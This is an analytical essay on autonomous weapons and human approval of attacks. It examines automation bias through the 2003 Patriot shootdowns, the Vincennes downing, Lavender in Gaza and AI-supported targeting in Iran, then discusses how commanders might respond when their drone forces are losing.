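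The rule probably helped keep the test from becoming routine, but there may be other reasons. Commanders whose own troops are a few hundred metres away have little use for a weapon that attacks everything it encounters. It is also unclear how far the rule extends. Terminal guidance can comply because a pilot has already chosen the target. An interceptor such as the Octopus, which is designed to destroy drones without approval for each one, complies only if the rule exempts air defence or covers only attacks on people. The more recent tests in Crimea that a former defence minister described would be harder to reconcile with the rule.

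### Britain, Russia and China

British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes one as saying "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. As of June 2026, there were no reports that British forces had changed their practice.

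The official's reason concerns the enemy's scruples and does not address whether British weapons would fight better without the check. A senior American special operations officer, quoted in the same Semafor summary, was more concerned about accidents and said troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

Russia has not publicly explained all that it has done with autonomous weapons. The Zaporizhzhia strike is good evidence that its forces have used a drone that chose its final target without an operator, and the V2Us without modems are further evidence of this. Little is known about the orders governing the use of these weapons. Russian commanders may have general permission to use them, or the drones may still count as an experiment. Russia's proposal to define autonomous weapons by the deaths they cause would keep future rules narrow, but it doesn't show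 what Russia's current rules are.

China has stated official positions, but there is no combat to compare them with. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described the weapons it was concerned about as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start. A drone with a working stop button would fall outside that description, even if it selected every target by itself. The description shows what China might agree to ban, but not whether its commanders require human approval for an attack. American and British officials who assume they don't may be right, but they have published no evidence.

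### Removal, loosening or preparation

Only Russia has clearly removed the human check in combat, and the evidence covers only certain drones. Ukraine may have done so once. Both cases come from a front where jamming cuts the link to human operators anyway, which suggests that battlefield pressure mattered more than any change of doctrine.

The United States has mostly made preparations, though it has also loosened some controls on how weapons reach the troops. Nobody has shown that American crews who had to approve attacks in 2022 have since stopped doing so. This is only limited reassurance, because the Pentagon won't discuss how it has applied the directive to specific weapons, and outsiders would probably learn of a change late, as they did in Ukraine.

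Preparation also makes it quicker to remove the human check later. Once an armed force has the weapons, a doctrine that anticipates their use and suppliers who cannot object, a commander under attack may need only to give an order or change a software setting. The rewritten directive could make removal harder or easier. If it keeps the senior review for offensive weapons and requires operators to supervise them, it will be stricter than the 2023 text. If it extends the exemptions for weapons that defend bases and vehicles to weapons that attack targets on enemy territory, the Pentagon could field these offensive weapons without a waiver, and without having to notify Congress of one.

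## How a human check can remain on paper and stop working

An armed force can require a person to approve every attack and still lose the protection that rule provides, because the person may begin to approve whatever the software proposes. The best evidence comes from official inquiries into combat accidents in 1988 and 2003. Survey experiments have since measured how readily people follow a machine's advice. The public evidence on AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran consists mostly of press reports.

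### How approval becomes a formality

The simplest cause is too many targets. When software proposes more than the operators can review, as in the earlier example of a fast drone raid, they are likely to spend less time on each. The records may not show this, since an approval after four seconds can look the same as one after four minutes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that American units using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Each person accounted for about 100 times as much of the output. That does no harm if the software took over only the collecting and copying of data, but some of the 2,000 may also have caught mistakes.

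A human check can also stop working when the person has too little time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for time-critical defences and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds might prevent approval by reflex, but it is too short to ask another unit what it sees. Even a full minute is of little use to someone with no other information to consult.

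Without independent information, a human check can be worthless even if the operator is careful. Suppose a crew's screen shows eleven enemy missiles during a war, but two are really friendly aircraft. If the crew knows nothing beyond the symbol on the screen, refusing to fire at two chosen at random would most likely let two missiles through and save neither aircraft. The crew's best policy is to fire at all eleven, which is also what a careless crew would do, so approving everything is not always a sign of bias. A person can improve on the software only by knowing something it didn't use or noticing something it misread.

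Penalties for delay also push operators to approve. If operators expect nine times as much blame for refusing a real threat as for approving a false one, it makes sense to approve whenever the chance of a real threat is above 10%. According to Kahn and colleagues, psychologists have found that people usually blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which would make an operator hesitate. But in air defence the incentive is often reversed, because a crew that waits may be the first killed.

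The last cause is trust built up by earlier correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good record can also mislead, because software that gets one target in 50 wrong still has a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right. Annett and Giordano add that commanders may judge the effects of a strike using the same data system that recommended it. The record of success then partly reflects the software's own assumptions.

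### What the Patriot crew could check in March 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's radar screen had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The Patriot's computer classifies objects by their flight profile and other characteristics and displays the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The Tornado had just begun to descend towards its base, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have.

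In principle, the crew could have tested the computer's conclusion in several ways. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why none of them worked.

| Possible check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Ask the aircraft's transponder for an encrypted reply | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about |
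| Ask for the simpler, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Compare with headquarters' picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, leaving only a radio relay through another battery |
| Wait for the flight path to change | The Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system |

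The unencrypted codes might not have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the aircraft most likely did not reply because of a power failure, which could have stopped both encrypted and unencrypted replies. Waiting was more likely to help, because the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure seems more reliable, since that inquiry had the flight recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. If the crew did have a minute, lack of time was a smaller problem than lack of information and a drill that discouraged waiting.

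*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and in accordance with procedures. A person had validly approved the attack, but that approval did not protect the Tornado.

### Two batteries that made the same mistake

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. One battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, and a second battery then made the same mistake. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), the two reports together strengthened the operators' belief that the threat was real. The command centre authorised the launch of two interceptors. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy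 Jet* (2004) also reports that both batteries and the command centre took the jet for a missile.

The second report would have been strong evidence if the two batteries had been likely to make different mistakes. If each independently mistook one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, both would be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million. But if both run the same software and the aircraft's flight path fits the software's description of a missile, the second report adds almost nothing. Shared drone software creates the same problem, but here people counted the shared error as confirmation. The published investigation did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. Unlike in the Tornado case, soldiers had also violated procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

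The conditions of the war made such mistakes more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but because real missiles were so rare, they made up 18% of the eleven American Patriot engagements. The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

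### What the Army changed after the Patriot shootdowns

Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how crews had come to place what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces this trust back well before 2003. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of firing early and not questioning the system. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions.

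According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had also lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the system for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing information better between units. The Army then developed new software and a new control team in the battalion's command post, modelled on a warship's combat information centre. The team was meant to replace the two people in a van who conducted each engagement.

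In a 2006 test of these changes, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley writes. The unit in the test had completed its training events without reaching the required performance standard. The test is therefore good evidence that new software and a new team did not solve the problem by themselves, but we can learn little from it about how well they would work with a properly trained crew. The request to release the software to the troops still took little account of the human errors found in the test.

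### The USS Vincennes, where the computer had the right data

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) showed from the ship's recordings that its Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly.

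The crew made two main errors. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, an operator selected it on his console, but his equipment kept scanning for transponder signals near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. Later, as the airliner approached, another crew member reported several times that it was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show that it was climbing the whole time.

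The officer advising the captain on air defence passed these reports on without looking at his console, which would have shown the true altitude. The captain relied on that officer and on large screens that could not show changes in altitude. He had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

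Investigators explained the false descent as "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they expect. In *The Fog of War*, the US Navy's chief historian, Cox (2018), says instead that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet that really was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a study held by the Naval Postgraduate School, also considered a track-number mix-up as a possible cause. The 1988 inquiry had ruled out only one kind of mix-up, on the data link between ships, so the question remains open. If Cox is right, the computer had accurate measurements but labelled them in a way that misled the crew.

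Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in the 1988 report. It had the aircraft's correct altitude and a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use, but people still had to conclude from these that it was an airliner. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

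The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing steadily, detected no fighter radar and correctly judged it to be an airliner. Cox writes that the captain didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed the more advanced ship had better information.

Fear of waiting too long also influenced the captain of the Vincennes. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then told commanders they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. The inquiry listed the memory of the Stark attack among the influences on the captain's decision.

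More trust in the computer would probably have helped on the Vincennes, and less would have helped in Kuwait, so simply telling crews to trust their machines more, or less, would prevent one kind of accident at the risk of causing the other.

### What the experiments on automation bias measured

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), recruited 9,000 adult members of the public in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

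Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see all of the aircraft's features. In most test rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

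People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That understates the adviser's influence, since people had little reason to change an answer the adviser agreed with. If half the advice was wrong, the adviser disagreed with them in half the rounds, however good they were at the task. If they changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they gave way in about 46% of those rounds.

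How often people followed the AI varied with how familiar they were with the technology. The estimated chance of switching was 19% for the least familiar, peaked at 29% for people with some familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. But these rates include switches after good advice as well as bad. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to accept help. The rates therefore measure how much people relied on AI, and only part of that reliance was automation bias.

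Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military education is a plausible reason, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. Some of the difference may also reflect timing, because the public took part at least 23 months earlier, when fewer people had used modern AI. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the results may not hold for officers during an attack.

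Both groups also saw a picture of the aircraft and made their own judgment before receiving any advice. The Patriot crew started with the computer's conclusion and had almost nothing to compare it with, so the experiments probably show human checking in fairly favourable conditions.

### The dispute over Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm the target was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

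The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about approval in seconds was probably wrong. They cite later reporting to argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement.

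If the 20-second figure is right, a shortage of time doesn't fully explain it. Giving ten minutes to each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or five weeks' work for 30 analysts. An intelligence service could spare that time, at least for people it had no urgent reason to attack. The content of the check would matter more than its length. Checking that the target is a man can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. At an error rate of 10%, the software would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000.

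If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision came earlier, when commanders set the software's certainty threshold. Analysts may then have checked every name conscientiously against a standard that was too low. The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is closer to the truth, because it comes from anonymous officers on one side and the military itself on the other.

### What is known about targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

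In 2026, the United States attacked thousands of targets in Iran in a short period. Kahn and colleagues consider AI-based decision support a key reason it could do so. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, also relying on press reports, says Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven during these operations.

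There is reasonable evidence that software made targeting faster, but very little about how well people checked its output. Judging that would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each target, how many recommendations they rejected, and how many approved targets turned out to be wrong. A commander who receives a recommendation within minutes could still take an hour to examine it. The warning about overreliance in the Pentagon's April 2026 doctrine doesn't show what reviewers did in practice.

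Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the campaign also produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the software's recommendations. These errors were not necessarily the AI's, since people may have supplied an outdated map or chosen a target without the software. In March 2026 a group of senators wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the bombing of a school in Minab and other civilian casualties in Iran. Their letter is not evidence that AI selected the school, and attributing the strike to AI would require findings from an investigation.

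### People also make terrible mistakes without machines

A defender of automated targeting can point out that people have often attacked the wrong target without it. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. On 23 March 2003, the day the Patriot destroyed the Tornado, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed poor communications and a changed battle plan, among other causes, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

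Not every accident involving an advanced system shows automation bias. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic.

The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Crews that questioned every alarm might have spared both aircraft but let a missile through.

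This is a strong argument against assuming that a person always makes an attack safer, but a weaker one for removing the person, because people and software can correct each other if they make different mistakes. Suppose software picks 100 targets and five are wrong. A reviewer with separate information who catches four of those leaves one wrong attack, but also refuses some valid targets. If the reviewer only repeats the software's conclusion, all five wrong attacks go ahead, and the review still causes a delay.

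### Which measures improve checking

Inquiries have recommended many ways to improve human checks, but there is much less evidence that these improvements work. The cadets' results suggest that training may help, with the reservations above. A short introduction to AI may not be enough and could even backfire, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some familiarity with AI relied on it most, more than people with none. Warnings also seem to have little effect. People followed an AI described as still in testing almost as often as one described as extensively tested, with a difference of less than two percentage points.

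The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises. By 2007 the Army had begun to move from drills towards active thinking and problem-solving, and Hawley called a trial of the new methods a tentative first step. In 1988 Admiral Crowe recommended that the Navy separate crucial information from the rest on its displays and consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The recommendation is sensible and closely fits the error on the Vincennes, but it doesn't show that the change would work in practice. The 2006 Patriot test cannot show whether a larger control team helps, because the unit's poor training could have hidden any benefit.

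The British inquiry also led to recommendations for a transponder check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. These would give crews better information, though they would not make anyone more sceptical of a computer. A warning might have led the Tornado's crew to follow the procedure for aircraft with a broken transponder, and a working transponder would have prevented the misidentification.

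An armed force could find out how well its human check works by planting false targets among the real ones in exercises and counting how many the operators reject. Airport security services do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The exercise would have to be as fast and crowded as combat, and give operators only the information they would have there. If they approved most of the planted targets, their commander would learn before a real attack that the check had stopped working.

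## What people do when their automated forces are losing

A commander who is losing has more reason to change the rules than one who is winning. There is no public record of a commander deciding what to do next while their automated force was losing to another. Most of the evidence comes from models, wargames and a case from the First World War. Only Ukraine offers combat evidence, and the losses there were mainly people.

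The commander can withdraw, send more machines, take manual control, loosen the machines' limits or attack whatever keeps the enemy's machines running. The government can also negotiate or threaten something worse.

### Withdrawing or sending more

In the earlier example based on Lanchester's square law, 80 drones fought 100 of equal quality and lost. When the smaller side is down to 40 drones, the enemy still has about 72. The smaller side has destroyed 28 enemy drones while losing half its force, and will destroy only 12 more if it fights until the rest are gone. A commander who withdraws at that point saves 40 drones and gives up less than a third of the damage the full force could have done.

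Withdrawal has practical problems, though. Many attack drones cannot fly home, and one without a radio link cannot receive the order. Troops may also depend on the drones for protection, and saving 40 machines would not be worth exposing 200 soldiers to attack.

Sending more drones works best early. Suppose the commander has another 80 in reserve. If they arrive after the first 80 are gone, they face the 60 surviving enemies and win with about 53 left, so the commander loses about 107 drones in total. If all 160 had attacked together, they would have won with about 125 left, a loss of only 35.

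Reinforcements won't help, however, if the enemy has found a flaw in the shared software. A small test can help the commander find out. Suppose that each drone normally has a 50% chance of surviving an attack, and that the commander estimates a 5% chance of a flaw that would doom them all. If the next five drones all fail to return, the chance of a flaw rises to 63%. After ten losses in a row, it is 98%. The test uses up a few drones and takes time that a commander under attack may not have.

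### Taking manual control

Manual control is attractive when a person can see the software making mistakes. A pilot might notice, for example, that the enemy is luring every drone into the same trap.

But pilots may not be able to fly everything the software was flying. If ten pilots can each manage five drones, only 50 of the 80 can fight. Under the square law, their strength falls from 80² = 6,400 to 50² = 2,500. Each hand-flown drone would have to destroy enemies 2.56 times as fast to compensate, but people usually react more slowly than the software. The pilots also have to work out what is happening before they can act usefully, and jamming may prevent them from taking over at all.

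In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre compares people in a future war between swarms to coaches on the sidelines, who could change the machines' general guidance but couldn't intervene in real time. They could still order a retreat or a different formation, and this may be the most useful kind of manual control when thousands of drones are fighting. There seems to be no public data on how often pilots save a losing automated force by taking over.

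### Loosening the machines' limits

Commanders may be able to loosen the limits just by changing a setting, and doing so can bring quick results. Suppose drones attack only when their software is at least 90% sure it sees a tank. In an hour they make 20 attacks, 19 of them on real tanks. The commander lowers the threshold to 60%, and in the next hour they make 50 attacks, 38 of them on real tanks. Correct attacks have doubled, but wrong ones have risen from 1 to 12.

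A losing commander who loosens the drones' targeting setting will first notice that they destroy more enemy tanks. Attacks on the wrong targets may come to light days later, if at all, and by then the looser setting may have become normal. The change may also fail to address the reason for the defeat. If enemy interceptors are destroying the drones before they reach the front, a wider choice of targets won't help.

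The enemy may also treat a change in autonomy as a message. In a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. In a real war the enemy might not notice such a signal, because it can't see the settings. It would see only faster or broader attacks and might take them for the start of a larger offensive.

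### Attacking operators, factories and networks

If the enemy's drones are better, killing the people who fly them may be easier than beating the drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) says Russia created its Rubicon drone centre in August 2024 partly in response to innovative Ukrainian drone units. Rubicon's combat detachments mainly target drone crews and supply routes well behind the front. They use radio reconnaissance to find operators up to 10 kilometres from the front, according to prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, which relays a Financial Times report.

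Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. It claims to have hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026). Even if this is true, much of the increase comes from the force growing to almost three and a half times its earlier size. The Foreign Policy Research Institute credits Rubicon with disrupting Ukrainian supplies so badly that some positions became impossible to hold, but says this had not been enough for a breakthrough.

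Ukraine does the same. One of its brigades says it has struck Rubicon's antennas and operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Rubicon's reckoning*. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told the Economist that since the start of winter, drones had killed or incapacitated at least 8,776 more Russian soldiers than Russia had been able to replace. The Kyiv Independent, which reported the interview, says Ukraine increasingly targets soldiers rather than equipment.

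Hunting drone pilots works only while drones need them. Remote control from a distant city puts pilots out of reach but makes their communications a more important target. If the drones need no pilots, the enemy has to hunt for repair crews, factories, programmers and data centres instead. Many of the people in these jobs and workplaces are civilians, and some of the networks the drones use may belong to companies in countries that are not fighting.

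Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects automation to push war toward attacks on civilians. He argues that war settles disputes partly because people suffer in it. If only machines are lost, neither side suffers enough to give in, so each looks for a way to hurt the other's population. This is theory, and attacks on civilians in Ukraine are weak evidence for it, since Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities long before drones dominated the front. But it suggests that replacing soldiers with machines could make civilians less safe.

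### Threatening something worse, or negotiating

A losing government might threaten to bomb cities, attack satellites or use nuclear weapons if it has them. If the enemy gives in, the government doesn't have to carry out the threat, but if the enemy doesn't believe it, the government must either carry it out or back down in public. Gartzke argues that losing robots reveals little about how much suffering a country will accept, so a government that has risked only machines may have particular trouble being believed. It might then put people in danger just to show that it is serious.

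The losing side can negotiate to save what its machines are about to lose, but the enemy is likely to demand more when it is winning. According to Gartzke, a battle between machines can still help the two sides reach a deal by showing them whose machines are better. This helps if they disagreed about strength, but does little if they disagreed about who would endure more. The losing side may also believe that its next software update will reverse the result.

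Drones like the later V2Us, which have no modem, can't receive a ceasefire order. Any already flying could attack after the ceasefire begins, and the other side might take this for a deliberate violation. Both governments would need to know how long their drones can keep flying and allow for this in the terms.

### Prospect theory and the sure loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. They judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, often what they had before. Each further loss hurts less than the one before, so a large gamble can seem better than a certain loss.

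In one experiment, participants chose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

Suppose a government can settle a war and lose 60, or fight on with a 20% chance of losing nothing and an 80% chance of losing 80. The average loss from fighting on is 0.8 × 80 = 64, so settling is slightly better.

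In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of losing x is proportional to x to the power of 0.88. A loss of 60 then feels like 36.7, and a loss of 80 like 47.3. An 80% chance of losing 80 would feel like 80% of 47.3, or 37.8, so settling still seems slightly better. But they also found that people give likely outcomes too little weight. By their formula, an 80% chance of a loss counts as only about 67%, so the gamble feels like 31.6 and fighting on looks better.

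The prediction depends on the reference point. If the leader has already accepted the loss of 60, settling feels like no further loss, while fighting on offers a 20% chance of regaining 60 and an 80% chance of losing another 20. In prospect theory, losses also hurt about twice as much as equal gains please. With the same estimates, the possible gain has a weight of 9.6 and the possible loss a weight of 21.0, so the leader settles.

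How commanders respond to losing drones may therefore depend on what they expected the drones to do. If they wrote the drones off at launch, prospect theory gives little reason to expect a reckless response. If they had counted on the drones to hold a town, they may see its fall as a loss and gamble to avoid it. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were individuals making imaginary choices about money, so their results are at best a rough guide to how a military staff would behave.

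### Gambling for resurrection

A leader may have a reason to gamble even without feeling any of this. In the same example, suppose the leader falls from office if the country loses more than 20.

| Choice | Possible losses | Average loss | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 60 for certain | 60 | 0% |
| Fight on | 0 (20% chance) or 80 (80% chance) | 64 | 20% |

A leader who cares only about staying in office fights on, and the country loses an average of 4 more as a result. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The leader would still fight on if the chance of losing nothing were only 1%, which would raise the country's average loss to 79.2.

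Most leaders presumably care about their country too. Suppose a leader gives the country's losses full weight and values staying in office at V points. Fighting on adds 0.2V and costs 4, so the leader gambles only if V is greater than 20. Fear of punishment can instead make settling more attractive, for example if a leader who loses 80 goes to prison while one who settles at 60 merely retires.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explained such gambles by the leader knowing more about the war than voters do. Voters can't easily tell whether fighting on is wise, and their attempts to hold the leader to account can reward risk-taking. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders can gamble even when everyone has the same information. Once a war has gone badly, voters have no reason to keep the leader, so they can't credibly promise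 in advance to do so.

The enemy could prevent the gamble by offering terms that limit the loser's loss to 20. But if one side's loss is the other's gain, the enemy can expect to gain 64 from a longer war, before counting its own costs, so offering those terms would mean giving up 44. In Goemans and Fey's model, the stronger side offers acceptable terms only if the outcome matters more to its own leader's supporters than to the losing leader's supporters.

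Prorok (2018) argues in *Led Astray* that leaders responsible for involvement in a civil war expect more punishment for doing badly, and so have more reason to prolong it. Croco, in *Peace at What Price?*, also links leaders' culpability to decisions to prolong wars. A defence minister who staked a career on an automated force could be in this position, and might be slower than the rest of the cabinet to admit that it had failed.

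*Rebel tactics* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2017) gives another reason to keep fighting. Rebel leaders close to defeat hold out in the hope that conditions will change, especially when military fortunes are volatile. Drone warfare could encourage the same hope, because a new frequency or a software update might undo a disadvantage.

The two main theories would call for different remedies. Prospect theory applies to anyone who feels a loss, including a drone crew whose jobs are safe. A fresh commander with a different reference point might decide better. Gambling for resurrection applies even to calm, well-informed leaders if they would lose their position in a defeat. Better information about the battle would not help in that case, but promising them a safe retirement might.

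### Germany removes a limit in January 1917

The case Goemans and Fey chose resembles a decision to loosen a machine's limits. By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders were pessimistic about the war. They also believed that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, because the only other reward they could offer the working class for its sacrifices was political reform, which they refused to make.

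On 9 January 1917, Germany decided to lift the restrictions on its submarines' attacks from 1 February. This might starve Britain of shipping and force it to negotiate, but it would probably also bring the United States into the war, as the generals privately expected. If Britain held out until American help arrived, Germany would face a worse defeat. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without the plan.

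The United States entered the war in April 1917. Germany lost the following year, and its monarchy fell. In January 1917, Germany had changed the rules about which ships its submarines could sink, though the submarines themselves had hardly changed. The rules for an automated force could change much faster.

Goemans and Fey chose this case because it illustrates their model, and they say it can't replace a test on many wars. It also involved a few men who had argued about submarines for two years, and a drone commander with ten minutes to decide might behave quite differently.

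### Why losing a drone provoked less retaliation

Wargames about lost aircraft suggest the opposite. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an uncrewed Predator drone, and three lost an MC-12 and the four people on board. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned people to the two versions, which were otherwise identical.

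| What the teams recommended or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A need to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Worry about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Seven games are still very few, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths weren't the only reason for the difference.

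The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. But they also proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one team threatened to strike if there was another attack.

Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels and supply convoys that Turkey supported in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

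There could be more incidents, even if the milder response makes each one less likely to escalate. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Speaking about his research, he said that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

### When the machines are the main force

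The loss of one Predator left the players' imaginary military almost as strong as before. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated losses could provoke stronger responses if they seriously weaken a country's forces. He adds that a country with few drones would reach that point sooner.

Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and needs 300 to hold its front line. The first 700 losses cost it only money. After one more, it starts to lose territory, and soon afterwards the soldiers the drones were protecting start to die. A government that barely reacted to losing the first drone might therefore react very strongly to losing the 701st.

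Players in the games showed restraint because they were less angry when nobody had died and because they saw little need to weaken the enemy. If machines are the main force, leaders may also be less angry for a while, but they will need to weaken the enemy, because the side that is losing its drones is losing the war. They may also face removal from power, which the players did not.

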